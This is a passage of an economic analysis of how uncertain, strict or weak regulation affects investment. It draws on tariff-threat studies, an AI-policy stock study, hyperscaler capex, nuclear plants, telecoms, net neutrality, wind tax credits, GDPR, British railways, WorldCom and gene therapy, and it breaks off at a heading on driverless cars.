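Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, it had normal access to the US market for only a year at a time. Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to revoke that access, and the House of Representatives voted to do so three times, but China never lost it. In 2000 the average US tariff on Chinese goods was 4%, and it would have jumped to 31% if China had lost normal access. Membership made the 4% permanent. Because the tariffs charged hardly changed, researchers can study the effect of removing the threat of higher tariffs almost in isolation.

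In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) compared thousands of products and found that China's exports to the United States grew faster where the threatened tariff had been higher. In its summary of the paper, the American Economic Association notes that exports boomed for textiles, which had faced a high threatened tariff, but not for vegetables, which had faced a low one. Handley and Limão estimated that ending the threat raised China's exports to the United States by about 38%, roughly a third of their growth from 2000 to 2005.

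The study could test two other explanations unusually well. If Americans had just wanted more of these products, imports from other countries should have grown too. If Chinese factories had become better at making them, exports to the rest of the world should have grown. The link to the tariff threat remained after the study accounted for both, and it appeared only in industries where companies had to pay a large cost to start exporting that they couldn't recover if they left. This is strong evidence that the threat had been discouraging investment, although the study measured exports and prices, not capital spending.

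The role of uncertainty is less clear. Ending the threat made tariffs more predictable, but it also lowered the average tariff exporters could expect. Handley and Limão attributed a large part of the gain to predictability. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian concluded that the expected tariff mattered more than the uncertainty around it. They estimated that traders saw about a 3.2% chance each year that China would lose its status, which added less than one percentage point to that year's expected tariff.

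A small yearly risk adds up over a long-lived investment. With a 3.2% chance each year of losing normal access, an exporter planning for ten years faced about a 28% chance of losing it at some point. The same arithmetic applies to a data centre whose owner fears a severe new rule.

Alessandria and colleagues also found that trade rose before each yearly decision and fell once Congress had renewed China's status. Importers could stock up early to avoid the possible tariff, much as a developer might hurry to qualify for an exemption. The threat had also partly shielded US manufacturers from Chinese competition, and when it ended, their sales and employment fell by at least 1%.

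### AI-policy news and share prices

Little of this research is about AI. The closest study is *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both an AI term and a word connected with risk or uncertainty. Shen then sorted them into 18 topics using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Shen dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk and matched the rest to a standard list of AI harms by comparing the wording of the two.

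This produced four daily measures of AI-risk news. One is labeled "Misinformation", but it is closer to a measure of AI-policy news. It comes from a single topic about elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU AI Act, a White House executive order and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies.

Shen then estimated how each company's shares moved when there was more of this news than the previous day's level predicted. Each month, a hypothetical investor bought the fifth of stocks that responded most positively and sold the fifth that responded most negatively. After adjusting for other known influences on share returns, this strategy earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or about 6% a year. Shen argues that such news usually makes AI policy clearer, so the stocks that rise on it do badly when policy is unclear,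 and investors demand a higher return for holding them. Shen found no reliable premium for the other three measures.

If that is right, unclear AI policy makes it more expensive for some companies to raise money. But the evidence for a premium depends on the method. Without the adjustments, the portfolio earned 0.43% a month, not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Shen varied the portfolio's construction and adjustments, only 24 of 75 estimates were significant, most of them at a lenient threshold. A different method, which estimates the reward for exposure across all stocks each month, gave a significant premium in all 30 versions.

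The gap in exposure between the two groups also shrank quickly. In the month after the investor bought the companies, it was about a twentieth of what it had been when Shen sorted them. A premium of 6% a year seems large for such a small difference.

The "policy clarity" explanation is the weakest part. The measure counts news without distinguishing final laws, which settle questions, from new proposals, which raise them. Its daily surprises have almost no correlation with changes in the general policy uncertainty index, though one might expect a negative one. It also earned a premium before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when governments had far fewer AI rules to clarify.

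Shen found that companies with more exposure to the measure tended to invest more, and saw this as consistent with Gulen and Ion's results. But Shen measured investment as growth in total assets, which also rises when a company buys a competitor or accumulates cash. Exposure measures how a company's shares respond to AI-policy news, not whether the company builds more when policy becomes clearer.

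### Do these estimates apply to the hyperscalers?

The table applies three of the estimates to $730 billion, the midpoint of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending plans, as if these companies behaved like the ones in the studies.

| Event | Source | Fall in investment | Share of $730bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uncertainty index doubles | Gulen and Ion | 8.7% | $64bn |
| The index rises as it did from 2005–06 to 2011–12 | Baker and colleagues | 6% | $44bn |
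| A national election year | Julio and Yook | 4.8% | $35bn |

These sums are large, but each is smaller than the roughly $90 billion that the same companies added to their 2026 plans between January and October. Policy uncertainty could be holding back tens of billions of dollars while total spending still rises quickly, so the totals can't show whether uncertainty reduces investment or by how much.

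The effect on the hyperscalers is probably smaller than the table suggests. The 8.7% is an average over more than 10,000 companies, most of which, unlike the hyperscalers, could wait without losing a once-in-a-decade market to a rival. Baker and colleagues also say that uncertainty can reduce investment by raising the cost of borrowing, but a company that pays for construction out of profits avoids most of that cost. This protection is weakening as the hyperscalers borrow more.

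Recent data fit the idea that demand for AI is the stronger force. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures US companies' exposure to AI use by how closely their share prices followed growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. Companies' capex grew about 9.15% faster for each standard deviation of extra exposure to general AI use. Exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, had no separate link to capex.

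That 9.15% is about the same size as Gulen and Ion's estimate for a doubling of the index, but in the opposite direction. The two don't cancel out, because Borri and colleagues compared companies with one another and didn't study policy. Their result can't show whether all of these companies would have built even more under settled rules.

The older estimates probably fit neoclouds and independent developers better. These companies have few other sites to move equipment to, so they resemble the companies that cut investment most in Gulen and Ion's sample. But a neocloud with a signed tenant has a strong reason to keep building, as long as its lenders agree.

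## Strict and changing rules in earlier technologies

Nuclear power, telecoms, wind farms and European start-ups offer a closer look at how particular rules can stop projects or make them more expensive, which an average over thousands of companies doesn't show. In each case, however, something besides the rules also raised or lowered investment.

### Nuclear power: building to rules that kept changing

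In the 1970s, US regulators kept adding safety requirements for nuclear reactors and often applied them to plants already under construction. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026), the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. A 1971 court decision led to new rules that affected 88 reactors. Regulators added more requirements after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979.

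The US Energy Information Administration's 1986 study, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, covers 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. The costs below are in 1982 dollars and exclude interest, so they mainly reflect how much labour, material and equipment each plant needed. The final costs of a few of the newest plants are estimates because those plants were still unfinished.

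| Construction began | Cost estimate at the start ($ per kW) | Final cost ($ per kW) | Estimated time (months) | Actual time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The cost, including financing, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest plants to $3,100 for those started in 1974–75. Only about a quarter of the increase came from interest, rising prices and longer construction. The rest came from using more labour, materials and equipment, so slow approvals alone can't explain the increase.

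In *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined where the extra work came from. The chapter *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* reports that building a typical plant started in 1967 took 3.5 hours of manual labour per kilowatt, while plants due to open in 1982–85 took 21.6. Steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for an ordinary building, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures.

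Pielke blames changes in the middle of construction for much of this. He cites a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, in which the typical reactor under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much and took 2.2 times as long to build as reactors finished earlier. But the 2.8 figure includes a rise in costs that was under way well before 1979, because the reactors that finished later had also started later. In the table, the final cost rises by 70% between the first group and the second, and the average plant in the second group opened before the accident.

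Pairs of similar plants make a better comparison. Florida Power & Light finished one reactor at St. Lucie in 1976 and another in 1983. It intended them to be identical apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management, and the second cost about 50% more. In Illinois, Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90% more than the two it had finished at Zion a decade earlier.

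Even so, costs varied widely among plants built under the same federal rules at the same time. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was on course to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and Duke Power's McGuire plant $840. Experienced utilities built more cheaply, and the Energy Information Administration found that utilities acting as their own construction managers had costs about 35% lower than those that hired an outside manager. It could not separate the cost of rule changes from the cost of poor management, because both lengthened projects.

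In later research, too, the effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks the cost of one standard design into 61 parts. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules raised many of these indirect costs, but so did designs that weren't ready when construction began and low morale among workers who had to redo their work.

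The evidence from other countries that American nuclear costs were a policy choice is weaker than it seems. Pielke cites as proof France, which built a series of similar reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and South Korea, where costs fell by about 40%. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and other charges, and that the Korean figures come from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. In the same data, costs rose from the 1970s on in almost every other country.

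### Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors

The rules that followed Three Mile Island can't explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. The last order came in 1978, the year before the accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey noted in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. About 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, according to Hultman and Koomey (2013).

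The best rival explanation is that the country no longer needed the electricity. Growth in demand fell from 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972, which doubles demand in about ten years, to 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1982, which adds only 29% in ten years. Utilities had planned for the faster rate, so they had far more capacity than they could use. Interest rates also reached about 20% around the time of the accident, and by 1981 most utilities' credit ratings had worsened.

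Slow demand and high interest rates hurt coal plants too, so comparing them with nuclear plants helps show what was specific to nuclear power. From 1972 to 1983, utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. The real cost of a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold since 1971, compared with about threefold for a coal plant, and coal plants still took about five years to build. Regulation probably explains part of this difference. But a reactor also costs more upfront and takes longer to build than a coal plant, so a utility short of cash and unsure of demand would drop the reactor first anyway.

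The timing rules out the accident as the cause of the collapse in orders, but not regulation, which had been tightening since 1971. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, a thesis submitted six months before the accident, Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. She found that public participation in licensing had already added a lot to costs, and traced this to the regulators' inability to resolve certain issues.

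The rules may have made plants safer, so the higher costs also don't prove that the regulators overreacted. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), one of the few papers to estimate this, found that plants whose operating licences took 10% longer had about 4% fewer reported low-level safety incidents a month. The comparison can't show that the longer review caused the difference, and low-level incidents are only a rough guide to the risk of a serious accident.

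### Telecoms: having to share a network

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. Regulators based these prices on the cost of building a new, efficient network, regardless of what the owner had spent. *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks* sets out the objection that this left the owner with the risk while competitors kept the option to wait. A competitor could rent a few lines for a short time and give them up if business was bad, but the owner couldn't get back the money it had spent on them.

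Suppose a network costs 100 to build and will be worth 130 if demand is strong and 80 if it is weak, with equal chances. Its average value is 105, so the owner expects to gain 5 and builds. If a sharing rule lets competitors lease lines cheaply, and they do so whenever demand is strong, the network is worth only 115 to its owner in that case. The average falls to 97.5, and the owner doesn't build. Making the rule clear and permanent wouldn't change that decision, because the problem is the rule's strictness.

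Whether the rule discouraged investment depended on what competitors would have done without it. Ingraham, Singer and Crandall (2004), in *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment*, argued that competitors leased lines at low regulated prices instead of building their own. Willig, in *Investment Is Appropriately Stimulated by TELRIC*, argued that the regulated prices encouraged investment. MCI, which competed with the local telephone companies, filed Willig's paper as evidence in a regulatory case.

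The dotcom boom makes it hard to tell whether the rise in total investment after the act supports Willig. Broadband Breakfast reported on a study in which telecom investment and jobs rose for five years after the act, while later deregulation brought no increase in investment by the large established companies. But those five years coincided with the boom, when investors were paying for almost anything connected to the internet. American Action Forum's *The Real History of Title II and Investment* (2015) criticised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, for citing this period as evidence that strict rules were harmless without accounting for the boom.

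The rule also affected few lines at first. In late 1998 competitors served 2.4% of local lines, and only about 250,000 of their 4.3 million lines used connections leased under the sharing rules, according to Brookings' *The 1996 Telecom Act Three Years Later*. The rule can therefore hardly have caused the boom. It might still have discouraged investment by owners who expected more leasing later, but investment was rising too fast for such an effect to show up in the totals.

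Network owners also didn't know the terms on which they would have to share their networks. Prices varied widely from state to state while lawsuits continued, and *A Report to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce* describes an eight-year battle over the rules. The terms were strict and uncertain at the same time, so the history of network sharing can't show how much harm strictness and uncertainty each did.

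### Net neutrality: both sides had figures

In February 2015 the FCC banned internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or favouring some of it for payment, a policy known as net neutrality. It did this by moving broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which Congress had written for telephone companies. Title II would also have let the FCC control prices. The FCC promised not to, but providers feared that a later commission might. Most providers said they accepted the basic rules on traffic, and their main complaint was about what regulators could do in future.

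Broadband providers invested $78 billion in 2014, up from $64 billion in 2009, according to the industry group USTelecom, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Title II Threatens US Broadband Investment according to US Telecom, others*. One forecast, in *Regulation and Investment*, was that Title II would reduce investment by 5.5% to 20.8%. At the 2014 level, that would be about $4 billion to $16 billion a year.

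Opponents of the rules soon found numbers that seemed to confirm this. *Does The Tumble In Broadband Investment Spell Doom* (Singer, 2015) noted that AT&T's capital spending was down 29% in the first half of 2015. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, later put the total loss of investment at $24 billion to $30 billion, according to Next TV's *Phoenix Center*.

Free Press, a group that campaigned for the net neutrality rules, reported that investment rose after they took effect. Telecom companies' spending on fibre networks rose 50% in one year, according to International Business Times' *Net Neutrality Debate*. Free Press (2018) also looked at companies that use the network and reported that capital spending on data processing and hosting, which includes many data centres, rose by $3.5 billion, or 26%, in the first year.

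Free Press compared spending before and after the rules, while the Phoenix Center estimated what providers would have spent without them. Investment can rise and still be lower than it would have been, so both could be right. AT&T's figure is weak evidence because it covers only six months at one company, and spending can change when large network upgrades start or finish, regardless of the rules. The hosting figure is weak evidence too, since demand for cloud computing was growing quickly anyway.

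The FCC voted to repeal the rules in December 2017. USTelecom later reported that capital spending had risen, and the Phoenix Center replied that the increase was small compared with the earlier loss. A rise so soon after the vote can't show whether the repeal increased investment, because providers plan networks well ahead. *Net Neutrality*, a later analysis based on company accounts, criticises the studies that both sides used during the repeal as short of time and data, and affected by partisanship and industry agendas. Its own figures end in September 2018, only nine months after the vote.

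Repeal didn't settle the policy either. The FCC voted to restore the rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Providers had good reason to doubt that any version would last. By Rodrik's argument, that doubt would weaken the effect of both the rules and the repeal.

### Wind power: the deadline that kept moving

Since 1992 the US government has given wind farm owners a tax credit for the electricity they produce. In 2013 the credit was worth about $23 per megawatt-hour, roughly 30% of the wholesale price of power, according to Resources for the Future's *Climate Benefits from the Production Tax Credit*. Congress usually approved the credit for a year or two at a time, and for many years a wind farm had to be finished before the credit expired to qualify. By the mid-2010s Congress had let the credit expire six times and extended it six times, according to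 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy*.

The table combines figures from EC&M's *Blowing It* and Evwind's *U.S. Wind Energy Construction Booms After 92 Percent Drop in 2013*.

| Year | New wind capacity (megawatts) | State of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43 | Followed an expiry in 1999 |
| 2001 | About 1,700 | Due to expire in December |
| 2002 | 410 | Expired, then renewed in March |
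| 2003 | About 1,700 | Due to expire in December |
| 2004 | 480 | Expired, then renewed |
| 2012 | 13,131 | Due to expire in December |
| 2013 | 1,084 | Renewed in January for one year |

The comparison is between neighbouring years in the same industry, with the same technology and mostly the same companies. Capacity fell sharply after each deadline and recovered before the next one, a pattern that no slump in the wider economy follows.

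Developers installed very little wind power in 2002 and 2013, even though the credit was available for most of each year, so the lack of a subsidy can't by itself explain those slowdowns. Developers had rushed to finish what they could before the deadline and, not knowing whether Congress would renew the credit, had few projects ready to follow. AWEA's *Wind Energy Outlook 2002* (2002), from the industry's trade association, describes several months of uncertainty before the renewal in March 2002.

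Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* also disputes that the slumps prove wind power needed the credit. Suppose a wind farm gains 20 with the credit and 2 without it, and the developer thinks Congress is 80% likely to restore the credit within a year. At a 10% discount rate, waiting is worth 14.9, compared with 2 for building now, so the developer waits even though the wind farm would be profitable without the credit. If Congress had abolished the credit permanently, the developer would have built the wind farm at once.

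Much of the apparently lost investment only moved to another year. The 13,131 megawatts built in 2012 probably included many projects that developers would otherwise have finished in 2013, so the 92% fall overstates the damage. By the end of 2013, a record of more than 12,000 megawatts was under construction, because developers could now qualify by starting work before the deadline instead of finishing it. The lasting damage came from hiring workers and setting up factories for a boom and then cutting back. Barradale found these costs to be high, and thought the cycle also discouraged companies from making longer-term investments.

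The cycle ended when Congress stopped letting the credit lapse. New wind capacity grew steadily from 2005 until 2010, according to the Energy Information Administration, helped also by more states requiring utilities to buy renewable power. Growth stopped in 2010 even though the credit was still available, because the financial crisis had left fewer investors with profits to set it against, and natural gas had become cheaper.

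### The GDPR and money for start-ups

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and use personal data in the European Union, with large fines for violations. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, so companies had two years to read the final text before it applied.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture funding for technology companies in Europe and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. Any extra fall in Europe was due to the GDPR if funding in both places would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the money per deal fell by 39.6%, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*.

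Jia and colleagues also directly estimated the change in total weekly funding for each type of technology in each country. It fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the think tank ITIF, used the same findings to claim a fall of more than 50%. Multiplying the two effects does give about 50%, but the direct estimate is much smaller.

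According to Competition Policy International, a later version of the study used deals from 2014 to 2019 and added other countries, such as Canada, China and India. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* gives its main result as a 36% drop compared with start-ups elsewhere, a comparison that some reports left out. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, European deals were roughly flat from 2017 to 2018, while deals elsewhere rose by about 50%. Flat funding is a third lower than funding that grew by 50%, so almost all of the reported drop is growth that Europe missed.

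The strongest objection to the study is that if something unrelated to privacy caused a boom in the United States and Asia, the method would wrongly attribute Europe's failure to share in it to the GDPR. The method also counts money that moves between regions twice. If Europe and America each start with 100 and investors move 10 from Europe to America, Europe ends up 18% behind although it lost only 10%. The method could also understate the GDPR's effect, because the law applies to American companies with European customers and may have reduced funding for some of them.

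The GDPR explains the details better than a general boom elsewhere does. According to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the effect was largest for young companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers. Strict privacy rules should hurt these companies most. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to invest alone.

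The timing is harder to interpret. Investors who backed a start-up in 2016 expected to hold their stake for years after the rules took effect, yet the study found a much smaller effect between adoption and enforcement than afterwards. Investors may have largely ignored the rules until they applied. Or they may have known what the rules said but been unable to tell how much compliance would cost until regulators started enforcing them.

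### Strictness and change do different kinds of damage

The nuclear figures allow a rough comparison of strict rules and changing rules. The Energy Information Administration found that, among plants that took equally long to build, each later starting year added about 9% to the cost. It attributed this increase to the rules already in force when work began, net of what the industry had learned. At 9% a year, the cost doubles over the eight years from 1966–67 to 1974–75. A plant that took 1% longer to build cost 1.2% more, which reflected rule changes during construction as well as rework and poor management. Construction times grew from 91 to 132 months over the same period, which would add about 56% to the cost.

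So strict initial rules may have raised nuclear costs more than later changes did, although the 9% also includes anything else that got steadily worse. Changes seem to have done more harm to schedules. Reactors with construction permits from 1971 to 1974 took about 120 months to build. Those with permits from 1975 to 1977 took about 100, even though they faced stricter rules from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment thought their builders might have learned to design for the new requirements, but warned that the numbers were small.

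Wind power most clearly shows the damage from changing rules, because the tax credit was generous and Congress kept reviving it after it lapsed. The GDPR is closer to an example of strict rules, since its text stayed the same after 2016, though unclear enforcement may have added to its effect. The telecoms disputes are too unclear to support a conclusion about either strict or changing rules.

*Data centres* have most in common with reactors and wind farms. Like a reactor, a data centre is built on a particular site, needs local approval and is expensive to alter halfway through. But it is exposed to rule changes for a much shorter time during construction. If there is a 10% chance each year of a major rule change, a reactor that takes 11 years to build has a 69% chance of facing one before it opens, while a data centre that takes three years has a 27% chance. In addition, most of a data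 centre's cost is in servers, which the owner can install last and move elsewhere.

Wind farms are a better guide to how developers might respond to a deadline, such as the date when a state ends a tax break or stops issuing permits. Some developers would move their projects forward to beat the deadline, so the drop in applications afterward would overstate the lost investment, as the drop in wind installations did in 2013.

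*AI models* are more like the online businesses that the GDPR covers. Starting early gives them little protection from rules on testing or use. Such rules would probably burden young companies with few staff the most, and investors may not know what compliance costs until officials enforce the rules. Net neutrality is also relevant where a law gives regulators powers that they promise not to use, because a company then has to judge who will hold those powers later. Network sharing would be a close comparison only if governments made companies lease computing capacity or models to rivals at regulated prices.

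The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is demand. Utilities were cancelling reactors when they already had more capacity than they needed, whereas companies that rent out AI chips in late 2026 have customers waiting. Projects can survive expensive rules when demand is strong. If demand for computing fell as governments tightened the rules, developers would cancel many projects, and it would be as hard to tell how many cancellations were due to regulation as it is for the reactors of the 1970s.

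## Weak oversight in earlier technologies

Too little regulation can also cost investors money. If weak rules allow a serious accident, a fraud or a glut, lenders may pull out, or the government may impose stricter rules than it would have needed earlier. Investors in British railways and American telecoms lost fortunes under loose supervision, but weak oversight caused only part of those losses, and harsh crackdowns were rarer than one would expect from this argument.

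### British railways: too many lines at once

In the 1840s British railway companies raised their money privately, but they needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so Parliament could stop any line it thought unnecessary. In 1844 a government Railway Board began examining proposals. It wanted Parliament to ration them so that the lines would form a single national network. According to Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (2015), Parliament ignored 35.5% of the board's recommendations. The board's role ended in July 1845.

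Small committees of members of Parliament (MPs) decided which railway lines to approve. An MP couldn't judge a line he had invested in or that mattered to his constituents, but two MPs on different committees could each vote for the line the other wanted. In 1846, for example, Viscount Pollington sat on the committee judging a railway in which Ross Mangles had several thousand pounds at stake, while Mangles sat on the committee judging a line that favoured Pollington's district. Both lines passed. Nobody can prove the two men had a deal, but *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) estimates that vote trading produced nearly a quarter of all approvals.

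Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Britain had only about 2,000 miles in service when the boom began. Approvals in 1847 and 1848 brought the planned network, including existing lines, to almost 12,000 miles. Companies had built about 60% of that network by 1852, but only about half of the new mileage Parliament had approved.

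Many of the new lines competed with old ones. In 1843, 72% of routes had no rival, but by 1850 only 32% of the established companies' routes had none. Managers often built branches they expected to lose money, because they feared losing more if a competitor built them. Campbell and Turner calculate that a company that did not expand would have faced even more competition. Each company therefore had good reason to expand, although all of them would have done better if none had. A regulator could in principle have prevented this by limiting total construction.

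By April 1850 railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends dropped from 7.0% of the capital invested in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, and they never got near their earlier level again. Lines that may have been approved through vote trading were worth less than the others. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage estimate that vote trading cost investors between a third of 1% and 1% of GDP, though some of that money went to landowners and contractors and so wasn't lost to the country.

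Bad forecasts are enough to explain most of the disappointing returns, though fraud also played a part. Odlyzko found that construction cost about 50% more than projected and that revenue was 30% to 40% lower. Running costs took about half of revenue, rather than the 40% companies had expected. Together, these errors reduce the officially projected return from 7% to about 2.5%, close to what railways were paying in 1850.

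Investors could have known that even 7% was optimistic. Until 1845, Parliament required a professional estimate of each new line's revenue, but investors thought these estimates too cautious and hoped for about 10%. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1846, the year it approved the most track. According to *Railway Mania*, a summary of research on the boom, most of the capital came from experienced people, often with local knowledge, so ignorance of business doesn't explain the mistake.

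It is also doubtful that a stronger regulator would have done better. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, points out that Parliament approved 49% of the proposals it considered in 1845, when it had the board's advice, and the same share in 1846, when it did not. It approved more lines in 1846 because companies had proposed more than twice as many. He also found that Parliament's disagreements with the board in 1845 were mostly few and small, which is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Turner's figure of 35.5%.

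The historian Mark Casson designed a railway network of 13,000 miles that could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain had by 1914. Odlyzko accepts that the real network was wasteful but doubts that planners in the 1840s would have done better. Most experts at the time wanted straight lines between big cities, and few realised how much traffic would come from the towns in between. Government planners would probably have shared this view and built even more of the wrong lines.

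Parliament didn't tighten railway regulation after the collapse. UK Parliament's *The Railway Commission* records that in July 1848 an MP complained that the railway regulator cost more than it was worth. In 1858 Parliament even stopped requiring promoters to show signed commitments from investors for most of a line's capital.

Investors were more cautious than Parliament. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes how they refused to buy ordinary railway shares but bought bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed return before ordinary shareholders get anything. This money helped pay for another 5,000 miles of railway in the 1860s. But the more companies relied on bonds and preference shares, the riskier these became, and that boom ended in crashes too.

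The railways themselves were a success. In 1849 *The Times* predicted that traffic would nearly double by 1875, and a leading financial analyst called such forecasts "visionary". Railway revenue had doubled by 1857.

### US telecoms: false traffic figures and false accounts

Internet traffic was growing by about 100% a year in the late 1990s, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, but people in the telecoms industry often said it was doubling every three months. Over three years, doubling every year would multiply traffic by eight, and doubling every three months would multiply it by 4,096. Traffic had grown at roughly the faster rate in 1995 and 1996, and people including Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, kept repeating the figure after growth slowed.

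Telecom companies built networks for the growth they expected. *The Economist*, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), reported that transmission capacity had risen 500-fold while demand had quadrupled. New fibre accounted for a fivefold increase, and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much data. Limits on laying cable would therefore have prevented only part of the glut. Many estimates put the industry's losses at around $1 trillion.

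WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company that also owned one of the largest internet networks, made the losses worse by lying about its profits. Its biggest expense was the fees it paid other carriers to use their lines. Executives recorded some of these fees as capital expenditure, which spreads a cost over many years and makes current profits look higher. WorldCom's own investigators also found exaggerated revenues (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). BTW Media cites a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company overstated its income by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002.

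The collapse of WorldCom's shares cost investors an estimated $180 billion, according to *Reports Link Ebbers to WorldCom Accounting Scandal* (Speer, 2003). The fraud can't explain all of that loss. It added $9 billion in false income over a little more than three years, or about $2.8 billion a year. Even if investors had valued the company at 30 times its yearly profit, the false income would have added only about $83 billion to its value. The wider telecoms slump probably caused much of the rest.

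The slump also helps explain the fraud. A case study from Auburn University traces the pressure on WorldCom's accountants to the 2000 downturn, when line costs were rising relative to revenue and some customers were going bankrupt. But the downturn can't have been the only reason, because the false accounts went back to 1999. The false accounts may also have prolonged the boom by persuading competitors that the business was more profitable than it was. Thornburgh (2003), who examined the company for the bankruptcy court, told the Senate about a "deeply problematic culture" and a lack of internal controls.

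Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about five weeks after WorldCom disclosed the fraud. The act required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts, and it created a body to supervise auditors. WorldCom's disclosure probably sped up the law, but Congress was already working on one after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The House had passed an accounting reform bill on 24 April, as a member noted at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on WorldCom.

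Telecoms companies cut their investment because they already had far too much capacity. Sarbanes-Oxley made it more expensive to be a listed company, but it didn't prevent companies from building networks. The older dispute over sharing networks continued separately.

The surplus of fibre capacity was large but temporary. If capacity matched demand before the boom, a 500-fold rise in capacity and a fourfold rise in demand left the industry with 125 times what it needed. With traffic doubling every year, demand would catch up in about seven years. Fibre lasts much longer than that, so it could still be useful to whoever bought it cheaply from the original owners.

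### Gene therapy: one death and a long delay

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled it, so he had little to gain from the trial. Researchers used a modified virus to carry a working gene into his liver. The virus set off a severe immune reaction, and he died four days later.

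Two monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, but the consent form Gelsinger signed didn't mention them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, found that the researchers had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The trial had reasonable rules, but nobody made sure the researchers followed them.

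Regulators then tightened the requirements for gene therapy trials and monitored them more closely, but didn't ban the therapy. The FDA's broadest halt came in January 2003, after a second child in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness. It covered only trials that used one class of virus in blood stem cells, and the FDA eased it in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

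The deaths and illnesses slowed the field for longer than the formal halts did. *Small populations, big impact*, a review of treatments for rare diseases, argues that reactions to news coverage were sometimes disproportionate and caused periods of hesitation. People are also less likely to volunteer for trials if they don't trust the researchers. According to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust*, Gelsinger's father wrote that research subjects wanted above all "to be able to trust the system".

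But gene therapy had produced few successes since its first trial in 1990, so investors would have had reason to hold back even without the accident. It is hard to say how much of the lost funding was due to safety fears and how much to treatments that didn't work well. The FDA approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. By then researchers had better viruses and understood the risks much better.

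### Driverless cars: Cruise and Waymo

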